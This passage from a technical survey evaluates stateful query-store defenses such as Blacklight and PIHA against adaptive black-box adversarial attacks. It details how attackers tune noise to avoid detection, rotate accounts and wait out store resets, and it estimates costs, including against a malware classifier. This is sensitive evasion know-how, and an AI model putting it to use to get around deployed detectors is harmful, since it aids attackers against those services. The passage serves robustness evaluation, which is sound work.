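Feng and colleagues reported that NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, so Blacklight raised the number by about 70%. Li and colleagues had measured about 12,600 queries for NES on the same dataset, which shows how much query counts depend on an attack's settings. A tester should run the same attack program without the defense and count the queries before saying how many the defense adds.

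*Query Provenance Analysis* gives similar overall success rates for OARS, 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. These figures may not be fully independent of Feng and colleagues' results, because their 18 results for PIHA, across six attacks and three datasets, also average exactly 87.72%. However, their 18 results for Blacklight average 83.5%, not 77.63%.

### Stricter thresholds and different hashes

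When a defender raises τ to counter OARS, the attack adjusts to the new threshold. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and found that attack queries grew farther apart as τ rose. At 0.7, all six of their OARS attacks still succeeded on more than 63% of inputs, while the false positive rate had more than quadrupled.

Raising τ stops the attack only when the required noise makes the query results useless. On CIFAR-10, this appears to require a τ too high to be practical. By the earlier estimate, avoiding collisions at τ = 0.9 takes noise of about 0.027, and NES still worked well at 0.05 against the default version of Blacklight. A threshold of 0.9 already reduces natural accuracy a lot.

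Changing how Blacklight computes its hashes did not help either. Feng and colleagues tried quantization steps of 20 and 100 instead of 50, and windows of 10 and 50 values instead of 20, resetting τ each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. With the new settings, OARS-NES succeeded on 96% to 98% of inputs, compared with 99% at the default, and OARS-Square succeeded on 93% to 97%, compared with 93%. A coarser quantization step rounds away more of the attacker's noise, but it also makes unrelated images look more alike, so the defender has to lower τ to keep the same false positive rate.

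They also replaced Blacklight's feature extractor with two widely used perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. OARS-NES still succeeded on 99% of inputs with PHash and 96% with PDQ. Both hashes are meant to recognize copies of a picture, but the results suggest that suitable noise can change an image's hash while leaving the classifier's scores informative.

### Combining defenses

An ensemble of Blacklight and PIHA rejects a query if either defense finds a collision. OARS treats the ensemble as a single defense and searches for parameters that evade both, so the attacker does not need to know which one rejected the query. If evading Blacklight requires noise of 0.008 and evading PIHA requires 0.012, noise of 0.012 will usually evade both.

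In Feng and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, OARS-Square succeeded on 95% of inputs against the ensemble, compared with 93% against Blacklight alone and 99% against PIHA alone, so combining the defenses added little or nothing. Random noise moves an image away from the store by both defenses' measures at once. An ensemble might do better if a query far from the store by one member's measure were necessarily close by the other's.

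A defender could also combine a query store with distorted scores. The adapt stage would still work, because it uses only whether queries are answered or refused, but the attacker would have to make progress with misleading scores. The alternating search by Fu and colleagues is one way to do this. A test of the combined defense would need both adaptations in the same attack, since the distorted scores might cause OARS-Square alone to fail.

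### Hiding or randomizing the refusals

If refusals reveal the threshold, the defender could instead answer every colliding query with a random label or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues discuss this idea but do not report testing it. They argue that an attacker could still recognize random answers from their distribution.

For example, an attacker sends a clear picture of a cat to a ten-class service, followed by 20 faintly noisy copies. Nearly all genuine answers would be "cat", while a random label is "cat" one time in ten. If the collision rate is c, the expected share of copies labeled "cat" is 1 − 0.9c. If 11 of the 20 copies are labeled "cat", the estimated collision rate is 0.45/0.9 = 50%, and the binary search can continue. Stronger noise makes the estimate less reliable because it changes some genuine labels too.

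Random labels would also mislead honest users. Feng and colleagues point out that sending the same photograph twice could cause it to be misclassified, producing an adversarial example without any change to the image.

AdvQDet avoids this problem by returning the stored prediction for the most similar past query. Ali, Azad and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that a user can still get a wrong answer if the similar image belongs to another class. The attacker no longer sees an explicit refusal, and a repeated label reveals little. But a defense that reused the full list of scores would still show a score-based attacker which queries collided, because two different images almost never receive exactly the same probabilities.

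The defense from Lee and colleagues still refuses queries but adds randomness to the similarity check. It works much like Blacklight, with a coarser quantization step of 80, and sometimes rounds a pixel value up at random. Two similar queries can look different by chance, so the OARS search may choose noise that is too weak to avoid collisions later.

They tested this part of their defense against the OARS versions of two hard-label attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary, on 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. For HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, the search returned noise of up to 13.7 brightness steps with the random rounding and 14.9 without it. The rounding reduced the noise by no more than about 10% in any of the four tests, so an attacker could offset it by adding slightly more noise than the search returns or by setting a lower c_max.

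The success rate was also 0% without the random rounding, so the experiment does not show that randomness stopped the attacks. Neither attack succeeded against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for Boundary. Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks were probably weaker or had a harder task. The ImageNet results are more informative because the same attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images against Blacklight. But no successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

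Lee and colleagues did not test OARS-NES or OARS-Square. A score-based attacker may cope better with the strong noise that the defense requires, because scores remain informative at distances where most labels no longer change. Other recent defenses detect patterns across many queries. Their designers reported that these defenses resisted OARS, but Ali and colleagues later defeated them with other attacks.

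## Building an adaptive hard-label attack

A hard-label attacker also has to keep queries far enough apart to get answers, but labels are informative only near the decision boundary. Finding the boundary and measuring its direction both normally require queries that are very close together.

### What is harder without scores

HopSkipJump finds the boundary by binary search. If its misclassified starting image is an ℓ2 distance of 20 from a CIFAR-10 original, successive queries are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31 apart. By the earlier estimate, noisy copies of an image stop colliding in Blacklight once the noise level reaches about 0.008, or an ℓ2 distance of 0.44, so the sixth query probably collides with an earlier one. The attacker then knows the boundary's position only to within 0.63, nearly a quarter of the perturbation budget of 2.77.

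A refusal also harms this attack more than it harms NES. NES averages many answers, so one missing answer matters little, but in a binary search the attacker needs each answer to know which half of the line contains the boundary.

The next stage, the gradient estimate, needs many labels from around one point. If the boundary is flat nearby and the point lies exactly on it, an estimate from n labels has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of about

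√(2n/(2n + πd))

With 100 labels and d = 3,072 this is 0.14, compared with 0.18 for 100 scores. At the boundary itself, the attacker needs only π/2 ≈ 1.6 times as many labels as scores to reach the same value.

The attack needs many more queries when the current image is away from the boundary. Most of a random probe's length runs alongside the boundary, and only a small part, typically s, points directly toward or away from it. The table shows how the number of queries grows with the image's distance from a flat boundary.

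| Distance from the boundary | Probes that get the less common label | Answers needed, relative to a point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| s | 16% | 1.5 |
| 2s | 2.3% | 4.9 |
| 3s | 0.13% | 44 |

At 3s, a batch of 100 probes usually returns 100 identical labels and no gradient, so a binary search that stops early weakens the next stage of the attack. Longer probes help because they avoid collisions and reach the boundary from farther away.

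### BoundaryRadial

The Boundary attack does not estimate gradients, and Feng and colleagues adapted it in the March 2023 version of their paper. The unmodified attack increases the size of its sideways steps, δ, when a high share of recent queries stayed misclassified and decreases it when the share is low. If it counts refusals as failures, the share falls and the steps shrink. The next queries are then closer together, so the defense refuses even more of them.

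BoundaryRadial prevents this by treating refusals separately.

1. Query several random sideways changes of size δ from the current misclassified image.
2. If the defense refuses too many of them, increase δ. Otherwise, adjust δ by the ordinary rule.
3. Try to move a misclassified image toward the original. If the defense refuses that query, skip the move and continue the sideways walk.

The search continues after a skipped move, because the next sideways step reaches a new point, where the inward move may no longer collide. For anyone implementing the attack, the later version of the paper has the correct rule for δ, which a sentence in the March version reverses.

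Feng and colleagues tested BoundaryRadial on the same stricter variants of Blacklight as NESRadial. They ran it only on images on which the unmodified Boundary attack had failed, so the fourth column gives the accuracy left after both attacks.

| Dataset | Variant | After Boundary | After BoundaryRadial too | Surviving images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel hashes | 91.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
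| CIFAR-10 | Neural hash | 23.8% | 12.4% | 48% |
| ImageNet | Pixel hashes | 76% | 30% | 61% |
| ImageNet | Neural hash | 62% | 55% | 11% |

On CIFAR-10 with pixel hashes, the unmodified attack barely lowered the natural accuracy of 91.6%, while the adapted attack succeeded on every image. Under the unmodified attack, pixel hashes look stronger than the neural hash on both datasets, so a designer who tested only with that attack would choose them. But the neural hash keeps more accuracy on both datasets under the adapted attack.

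The 55% left on ImageNet is weaker evidence for the neural hash. Boundary is a slow attack, so some of those images might also have survived it on an undefended classifier with the same query budget.

### OARS for HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Boundary

The later version of the paper applies OARS, which tunes an attack using the refusals it receives, to four hard-label attacks, changing up to three parts of each.

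For the boundary search, the attacker sets a termination distance r and stops when successive queries get closer than r. The attacker tunes r, starting from the current distance to the original image, to find a value that avoids collisions. If a query still collides, the attacker uses the previous query instead. This is the same as having stopped at 2r, so it takes no new queries. In the earlier example, the attacker would stop after the fifth query and accept an error of up to 0.63.

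HopSkipJump and QEBA estimate gradients using probes of a fixed length, so OARS tunes that length. Feng and colleagues used 10 rounds of 20 probes and accepted a refusal rate of up to 5%. For CIFAR-10, they searched lengths from 1 to 2, or about 5 to 9 brightness steps per pixel value. HopSkipJump's default probes are often more than a thousand times shorter. The same changes work for QEBA.

The third part is the step to a new image. HopSkipJump normally halves its step until the result is misclassified, which brings the queries closer together. OARS looks for the smallest step that avoids a collision and tries another gradient direction if the defense refuses the result. SurFree uses an angle to control how it mixes the direction toward the original image with a random perpendicular direction. OARS tunes how far this angle moves. For the Boundary attack, it tunes the sideways and inward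 step sizes.

The published settings are not enough to repeat the tests. For the image datasets, they include five retries per step for HopSkipJump and QEBA but no search range for the step size. They include no search settings for Boundary, so a tester has to consult the released code.

The table shows the success rates of the full OARS attacks, with the average number of queries per successful run in brackets. Each test used 100 inputs and a query budget of 100,000. HopSkipJump and QEBA were targeted, while SurFree and Boundary were untargeted.

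| Defense and dataset | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 82% (1,615) | 98% (1,294) | 81% (145) | 98% (3,302) |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 50% (27,620) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (1,006) | 38% (4,262) |
| Blacklight, CelebaHQ | 77% (31,512) | 93% (8,931) | 98% (167) | 73% (1,974) |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 76% (2,811) | 95% (1,384) | 67% (155) | 90% (915) |
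| PIHA, ImageNet | 91% (29,998) | 96% (22,947) | 100% (1,892) | 46% (1,278) |
| PIHA, CelebaHQ | 90% (30,934) | 100% (6,984) | 100% (175) | 70% (683) |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 100% (985) | 100% (675) | 98% (455) | 30% (398) |

None of the unmodified attacks succeeded on any image dataset. On malware, however, SurFree succeeded against IIoT-SDA on 91% of samples without any adaptation, in an average of 210 queries and with no collisions.

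The weak results probably have different causes. HopSkipJump succeeded on only half of the ImageNet images against Blacklight but on 91% against PIHA, so Blacklight itself seems to cause much of the difficulty. Successful runs used more than a quarter of the query budget on average, and some of the failed runs may have run out of queries. Boundary did poorly on ImageNet against both defenses, and its successful runs were short, so a larger budget might not help it much. A tester would first want to know how it does with the defense switched off.

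Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test of Blacklight with 1,000 images. HopSkipJump succeeded on 86%, QEBA on 97%, SurFree on 83% and Boundary on 99%, all close to the results of the smaller test. But in a separate comparison of Blacklight settings, the paper reports 86% for QEBA at the default setting instead of 98%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large with 100 images, so gaps of about ten points between attacks don't mean much.

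In that comparison, changing Blacklight's window length or quantization step never reduced any hard-label attack's success rate below 80%. Running Blacklight and PIHA together worked slightly better. HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 67% and SurFree's to 63%, below their rates against either defense alone, though QEBA still reached 91% and Boundary 89%.

### Why resampling is often enough for SurFree

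Replacing refused queries without tuning did not help HopSkipJump or QEBA on the image datasets, because their default probes are so short that every replacement collides too. SurFree gained most of its success from replacement alone.

| Defense and dataset | SurFree, resample only | SurFree, adapt and resample |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 79% (48 queries) | 81% (145) |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
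| Blacklight, CelebaHQ | 93% (56) | 98% (167) |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 74% (44) | 67% (155) |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 100% (555) | 100% (1,892) |
| PIHA, CelebaHQ | 100% (72) | 100% (175) |

Feng and colleagues attribute this to SurFree's random search and fast convergence. SurFree tests one new direction at a time and does not need a hundred labels from around the same point. If the defense refuses a query, another random direction usually works as well. The attack also finishes quickly, so the query store holds few of its images for later queries to collide with.

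Tuning raised the average query count by 97 to 111 on CIFAR-10 and CelebaHQ. The tuning search takes 5 rounds of 20 queries, which accounts for almost all of the increase. Against PIHA on these datasets, the extra queries did not raise the success rate. A tester can therefore try SurFree with resampling alone first and add tuning only for the inputs on which that attack fails.

### Attacks that do not need to count refusals

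An attacker who knows how a defense computes similarity can skip the tuning. Lee and colleagues built such an attack on Blacklight by modifying the Boundary attack's queries. For each query, their program divides the row of pixel values into blocks as long as Blacklight's window, picks one value at random in each block, and raises or lowers it by a full quantization step. On average, about five-sixths of Blacklight's sliding windows then contain a changed value. About 8 of the 50 hashes stay the same, which is fewer than the 26 needed for a collision.

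This is close to the guided transformation that Li and colleagues had tried without success. Lee and colleagues report that their version evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, but they show only one adversarial image and give no success rate. They also found that changing each chosen value by half a quantization step works about 65% of the time. This cuts the noise from about 11 brightness steps per pixel value to about 6, which could make the labels more useful.

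Another approach is to use fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* presents DPAttack, which raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of signs. It picks its first pattern from the frequencies in the original image, without any queries. On ResNet-50, this pattern reached the decision boundary at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise, so the search starts close to the usual budget of 0.05. Blacklight detected no runs of a randomized version of DPAttack, but it detected 95% to 100% of the runs of rival hard-label attacks. The six attacks that Feng and colleagues adapted date from 2021 or earlier, so a current test should include a newer search of this kind.

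### Learning the attack and the defense

OARS adjusts each parameter by a fixed rule. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program controls a hard-label attack as the attack runs. Its inputs include the number of queries used, the current distance to the original image and the share of recent queries that reached the target class. It earns most of its reward for reducing the distance.

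They applied this to two attacks. For HopSkipJump, the program controls the probe length, the number of probes and the step size. BAGS is a variant of the Boundary attack that draws smoother noise and concentrates it where the starting image differs from the original. For this attack, the program controls two step sizes and two noise settings. Against the strongest defenses, the program can also apply random transformations such as rotation and cropping.

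They also designed a defense with a learned policy. A neural encoder turns each query into a vector, and the defense keeps a list of the queries it has judged hostile. For each new query, a second program chooses the radius of a sphere around the latest hostile one. If the new query falls inside the sphere, the defense returns the classifier's second most likely class as if it were the true answer, rather than refusing the query.

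The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with 100 test pairs and 5,000 queries each. All attacks were targeted and had to come within an ℓ2 distance of 3, close to the budget of 2.77 that Feng and colleagues used. About half of the traffic in these tests was ordinary images with added noise.

| Defense | Attack | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | 5% | 100% |
| None | Learned | 100% | 100% |
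| Blacklight | Default | 0% | 15% |
| Blacklight | OARS | 1% | 50% |
| Blacklight | Learned | 98% | 78% |
| Sphere, fixed radius | Default | 0% | 7% |
| Sphere, fixed radius | Learned | 93% | 85% |
| Sphere, learned radius, then frozen | Learned against it | 30% | 2% |
| Sphere, retrained against that attack | Same attack, frozen | 0% | 0% |
| Both still learning, best run for the attacker | Learned | 5% | 23% |
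| Both still learning, best run for the defender | Learned | 0% | 1% |

With its default settings, BAGS succeeded on only 5% of images even without a defense, so its failure against Blacklight is not evidence that Blacklight works. With learned settings, the same attack succeeded on 98% of images against Blacklight and did better than HopSkipJump. A tester who discarded BAGS after its default run would have missed the strongest attack in the study.

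The comparison with OARS is less fair. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues gave the attacker no refusal signal and treated each refusal as a label other than the target. OARS depends on telling refusals apart from such labels, and real Blacklight does refuse openly. In Feng and colleagues' tests with visible refusals, OARS-HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images in an average of 1,615 queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' results do show that an attacker can adapt without visible refusals, but their program had trained on the defended classifier before the test, and the 5,000-query limit does not include that training.

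The advantage was also smaller on MNIST, where learned HopSkipJump succeeded on 52% of images against Blacklight and the OARS version on 46%. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the paper reports the same figures for both learned attacks on Blacklight, which is probably a copying error.

### Should the defense adapt too?

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defense must sometimes refuse to answer or mislead the attacker. Training a more robust classifier is not enough, because a classifier that always answers truthfully gives HopSkipJump the labels it needs to keep improving. But an attacker can also learn the best response to a defense that follows a fixed rule. The defense should therefore train against the best attack found so far, and each later attack and defense should in turn train against the best opponent found so far.

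The experiments support this argument better than the proofs do. The proof that truthful answers are not enough relies on a theorem that HopSkipJump converges to a stationary point, where small moves no longer reduce the distance, and on the assumption that this point lies within the perturbation budget. That assumption is true for many current classifiers, but a sufficiently robust one would have no adversarial example within that budget. Another proposition describes an attacker who earns a reward for every query that the defense does not flag, and who could therefore earn the maximum by sending unrelated photographs. The rewards in the experiments avoid this problem because most depend on progress toward the original image.

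In the table, an attack's success rate fell from 30% of images to 0% after the defense trained against it, but this result applies only to that attack. When both sides kept learning, HopSkipJump succeeded on 23% of images in the attacker's best run and 1% in the defender's best run, even though the setup was identical. A tester evaluating such a defense therefore needs several training runs and should report the one that is worst for the defender.

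The defense also didn't reliably protect against attacks it had not trained against. The paper states that the defense can fully withstand OARS, but OARS-HopSkipJump succeeded 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 against a defense trained on the learned attacks, the same rate as against Blacklight. Retraining against OARS itself reduced the rate to 5%.

The learned attackers also couldn't test one weakness, because they controlled only the attack settings and the image transformations. Near the boundary between two classes, the second most likely class is usually the one on the other side, so the defense in effect swaps the labels. An attacker who could tell which answers were false could swap them back.

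False alarms also give ordinary users wrong answers. During the attacks, the learned defenses kept natural accuracy between 91.4% and 91.7%, compared with 91.7% without a defense. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues sent only ordinary queries, accuracy fell to between 90.5% and 91.0%. The second range is more relevant for a service that is rarely attacked.

### Comparing hard-label and score-based attacks

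Score-based attacks did not always succeed more often than hard-label attacks, even though they use more information. The next table compares the full OARS attacks on the same defenses. NES and QEBA had the same targeted task, and Square and SurFree had the same untargeted task.

| Defense and dataset | NES (scores) | QEBA (labels) | Square (scores) | SurFree (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 98% | 93% | 81% |
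| Blacklight, ImageNet | 100% | 50% | 84% | 93% |
| Blacklight, CelebaHQ | 100% | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 67% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 92% | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| PIHA, CelebaHQ | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 97% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A targeted test of Blacklight on ImageNet that used only hard-label attacks would have missed half of the images that NES, a score-based attack, broke. Against PIHA on ImageNet, the hard-label attack SurFree broke every image, while the score-based attack Square failed on 13%. Even for a single defense and dataset, which type of attack does better can depend on the task. Against PIHA on CIFAR-10, hard-label attacks did better in the targeted test and score-based attacks did better in the untargeted one.

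The perturbation budgets favored the hard-label attacks on images. Feng and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 for all the attacks, but measured it in the ℓ∞ norm for the score-based attacks, NES and Square, and in the normalized ℓ2 norm, or root-mean-square size, for the hard-label attacks. Any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, but the ℓ2 limit also allows perturbations that change some pixel values by more than 0.05. Some of the hard-label attacks' lead over NES and Square may therefore come from their looser limit.

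The March tests on the stricter variants of Blacklight gave mixed results too. BoundaryRadial did better than NESRadial on CIFAR-10 with pixel hashes, reducing accuracy to 0% compared with 10% for NESRadial, but NESRadial did better in the other three tests. Its lead was largest on ImageNet with pixel hashes, where it reduced accuracy to 8%, compared with 30% for BoundaryRadial.

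## Choosing the attacker's limits on queries, accounts and time

An attack that fails within 5,000 queries may succeed within 50,000, so a success rate means little unless the tester states the attacker's limits. In *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, the March 2023 version of their paper, Feng, Hooda and colleagues gave NES about 13,000 queries per image (200 steps with 64 noise patterns each) and the Boundary attack 40,000. In the later version, they gave every OARS attack 100,000, the limit Li and colleagues had used for Blacklight.

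The query budget can change the conclusion of an evaluation. OARS-QEBA succeeded on 50 of 100 ImageNet images against Blacklight, and the successful runs took 37,924 queries on average. For the average to be that high, at least 15 of those runs must have needed more than 13,000 queries, so the success rate would have been at most 35% with a budget of 13,000.

### Setting the query budget

A tester can start by running the attack without the defense and raising the query budget until the success rate levels off. When Li and colleagues raised the Boundary attack's budget from 100,000 to a million queries, its success rate on undefended classifiers rose only from 74% to 79% on ImageNet and from 21% to 26% on MNIST. A defended classifier may need a larger budget, because the defense refuses some queries and the rest are less useful to the attacker.

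A budget of 100,000 queries is realistic for a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 queries per minute per user for Google Cloud Vision, so one user could send 100,000 queries in less than an hour. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand, those queries would cost $100 to $150.

Refused queries have to count toward the query budget. Default NES has a 96% collision rate, so counting only answered queries would understate the attack's length 25-fold. Restarts on the same image also count toward the budget for that image.

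Queries used for tuning also count toward the attacker's limit. The averages for OARS include the search for noise levels and step sizes, but not the preliminary work of choosing the search ranges. According to Feng and colleagues, this took about 1,000 queries (ten rounds of 100), once per dataset. OARS-SurFree needed 145 queries on average against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so an attacker interested in a single image would send about 1,145 in total. For an attacker with 100 images, the preliminary work adds about ten queries per image.

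### Accounts and the original detector

Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker, don't help against a store shared by all users. But if the defense keeps a separate store for each account, every new account starts with an empty history. A defense that appears to stop every attack when the tester allows only one account may then stop almost none when the tester allows 20.

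An attacker may not know which kind of store a service uses. Feng and colleagues describe a test with two accounts:

1. Send the same image from account A until the defense reacts. If it hasn't reacted after a set number of queries, the service probably has no stateful defense.
2. Send that image once from account B. If the defense reacts again, the store covers all users. Otherwise, each account probably has its own.

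The test uses up about 50 queries and one account against the original detector. The attacker can send the first image of the planned attack as the query from account B, so that query isn't wasted.

The test can give the wrong answer if the defense clears its history after an alarm, as the original detector may do. A shared store would then be empty when the query from account B arrived. To avoid this, a tester who expects an alarm after about 50 copies can send 30 from each account. The defense would then raise an alarm only if the accounts shared a store.

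After this test, Feng and colleagues ran the six attacks against the original detector without adapting them and switched accounts after each ban. The figures include the resources used for the test.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98% | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | 100% | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| NES | 100% | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | 100% | 948 | 19 |
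| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

Chen and colleagues had estimated that an attacker would need 6,377 accounts with label-only NES, 288 with the Boundary attack and 97 with their best adaptive attack. For the unmodified attacks, each account lasted roughly 50 queries in both studies, so the difference in accounts comes from the number of queries the attacks took. The adaptive attack made each account last longer, about 138 queries, but took 13,400 queries in all.

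Some of the newer attacks are more efficient, but their tasks were also easier. Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks that used only labels and measured the perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. In the later tests, NES and Square used scores, and Square, SurFree and Boundary were untargeted. HopSkipJump and QEBA are the closest comparison because they were targeted and used only labels, though under the looser ℓ2 limit. HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts and QEBA needed 19.

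Adapting an attack to a per-account store can be a mistake, because a tuning search of 200 queries would use up about four accounts, more than the whole unmodified SurFree attack uses. The attacker can also avoid bans altogether, as Li and colleagues suggest, by finding out how many queries trigger a ban and sending fewer from each account, for example 30 when the limit is 50.

Lowering the limit would make accounts run out sooner, but Feng and colleagues argue that it would also cause far more false positives. For a per-account defense, a tester can therefore report the success rate at several numbers of accounts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and let the operator judge how hard accounts are to obtain.

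### How long clearing the store delays an attack

A patient attacker can stop when the defense refuses a query and continue after the next reset, when the operator clears the store. If an attack needs Q queries and the attacker can send q of them per reset period before being detected, then

delay ≈ (Q / q) × reset interval

Li and colleagues tested this strategy against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. The fastest of five attacks, HopSkipJump, needed 1,121 queries and 1,092 resets, which would take about three years if the operator clears the store daily. It needed a reset for nearly every query because its default probes are so close together. The Boundary attack needed 2,285 resets, and the score-based NES attack needed 11,471.

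The three-year figure therefore applies to an attacker who has not adapted the attack. In the March tests, successful runs of untargeted NES with σ = 0.01 took about 300 queries, of which 2.4% collided. An attacker who stopped for the day after each refusal would finish in about a week. But Blacklight rejects only the colliding query, so the attacker doesn't need to stop. OARS-HopSkipJump finished in 1,615 queries on average without waiting for a reset.

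The claim also depends on the operator keeping a full day of queries. Li and colleagues put Facebook's rate at 300 million images a day. At that rate, a store that holds a million queries fills in about five minutes, so 1,092 resets take less than four days. Storing the whole day would need only about 600 gigabytes, but under the earlier model of false positives, Blacklight would reject about 45% of ordinary queries by the end of the day.

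*Query Provenance Analysis* makes a similar claim for its own defense, QPA, which links each new query to the most similar earlier one and judges whole groups of linked queries. The paper estimates that an attack would take 333 days, based on 6,721 queries per attack, 20.2 queries before detection and a reset every 24 hours.

The figure of 6,721 queries is an average over six attacks on four datasets, all without a defense. MNIST accounts for more than half of the total, mostly because NES took 49,570 queries there. An attacker would pick a fast attack, so the table repeats the calculation using the paper's figures for individual attacks, with results rounded up to whole days.

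| Attack and dataset | Queries needed | Queries before detection | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 combinations | 6,721 | 20.2 | 333 |
| NES, MNIST | 49,570 | 20.3 | 2,442 |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 13,237 | 17.7 | 748 |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 1,246 | 19.3 | 65 |
| Square, ImageNet | 346 | 17.8 | 20 |
| SurFree, CelebaHQ | 191 | 18.2 | 11 |
| SurFree, CIFAR-10 | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |

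These are rough estimates, because an attacker doesn't know when the defense will detect the attack. QPA only examines groups of more than 15 linked queries, so a more cautious attacker could send 15 queries per image each day, which should normally avoid detection. SurFree on CIFAR-10 would then take about 12 days.

The attacker can also work on many images at once. Queries based on different images are mostly dissimilar, so they form separate groups. With 100 CIFAR-10 images and 15 queries per image each day, the attacker sends 1,500 queries a day and has about 100 adversarial examples after 12 days, an average of roughly eight per day. Working in parallel helps a spammer who needs a steady supply, but it doesn't produce the first example much sooner, so it doesn't help someone who needs to disguise one particular image by the next day.

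*Query Provenance Analysis* reports that QPA detected 94% of the attack queries when four attacks ran simultaneously on different images. Each attack sent 200 queries without pausing for a reset, so the test doesn't cover attackers who do pause.

Chen and colleagues made their own estimate of the delay. If the original detector stores each query for 100 hours, an attacker with one account who waits out each of 97 alarms needs 9,700 hours, more than a year. SurFree used three accounts in the later tests, and waiting three times instead of using those accounts would take 300 hours, less than two weeks.

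In an experiment, the tester can clear the store whenever the simulated attacker waits. The number of resets is more useful to report than the number of days, because each operator can multiply that number by their own reset interval.

### What an adversarial example costs

Feng and colleagues priced the extra queries that a defense causes at 2023 rates of $1 to $1.50 per thousand. The roughly 640 extra queries that OARS-NES needs against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 add less than $1. The largest increase they report is about $18, for OARS-HopSkipJump on ImageNet. OARS-QEBA probably cost more, since its successful runs against Blacklight on ImageNet were about 10,000 queries longer.

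These figures leave out failed attempts, which the attacker also pays for. If a share s of attempts succeeds, the average number of queries per adversarial example is

queries per success + ((1 − s)/s) × queries per failure

OARS-HopSkipJump succeeded on half of the ImageNet images against Blacklight, in 27,620 queries on average. If every failed attempt used the full 100,000 queries, each adversarial example took an average of 127,620 queries, including failures, and cost $128 to $191. An attacker could reduce this cost by giving up earlier on difficult images. OARS-NES almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10, where each adversarial example cost about $3 to $4 by the same calculation.

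A defender can reply that forcing the attacker to use more resources is itself a success. Chen and colleagues presented their detector this way from the start, measuring those resources by the number of accounts. They also considered a version that remembers each user's last 10,000 queries. An attacker can empty this history by sending 10,000 unrelated images before each alarm. With 97 alarms, the extra queries raise the cost of an adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing the history costs the operator less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

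Faster attacks weaken this argument as well. SurFree needs the history emptied three times, which costs about $45, still far more than the roughly 25 cents the attack costs without a defense. But each emptying costs $15, so an attacker who can get a new account for less will switch accounts instead. At $5 per account, the accounts would cost $15 for SurFree and $105 for HopSkipJump.

Whether such sums deter attackers depends on what the adversarial example is worth to them. The extra dollar that OARS-NES costs against Blacklight would stop very few. Raising the cost counts as a success only if the defender can name attackers who would no longer find the attack worthwhile.

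Counting all queries equally can also be misleading. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that many classifiers filter out bad content such as malware. A query flagged as bad can lead to throttling or a suspended account, so it does the attacker more harm than a query labeled harmless. They found that existing hard-label attacks send many flagged queries, and designed versions that send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer.

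A flagged query in this sense differs from a collision because it depends on the classifier's label, not on the query store. Suppose every query costs $0.0015 and each flagged one also costs the attacker a $1 account. An attack of 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs about $500. With 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, it costs about $70, or about $83 if it also needs ten times as many queries in total.

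Penalizing flagged queries would change the ranking of attacks. Square starts from the bad input and stops at the first query that the classifier labels harmless, so the classifier flags every earlier query it answers. OARS-Square needed 615 queries on average against the malware defense IIoT-SDA, which looks like a small number only if flagged queries carry no penalty. The classifier flags only about half of HopSkipJump's probes at the decision boundary. The distinction doesn't matter for a classifier that tells cats from dogs, because neither label is bad.

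Operators could also penalize collisions more heavily, since OARS relies on refusals carrying little penalty. Suppose a service with a shared store bans an account at its tenth refusal. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, an honest user who sends 1,000 unrelated images has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a ban. An attacker with a 5% refusal rate gets about 200 queries from each account, so the 1,615 queries that OARS-HopSkipJump needs on CIFAR-10 would take at least eight accounts, plus those banned during tuning. But a user with a fixed camera, whose pictures nearly all collide, would be banned within minutes.

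## Computing and reporting robust accuracy

Once a tester has fixed the threshold and the attacker's limits, the remaining task is to turn the attack results into one figure. For a classifier without a query store, robust accuracy is the expected value of the worst case over all allowed perturbations:

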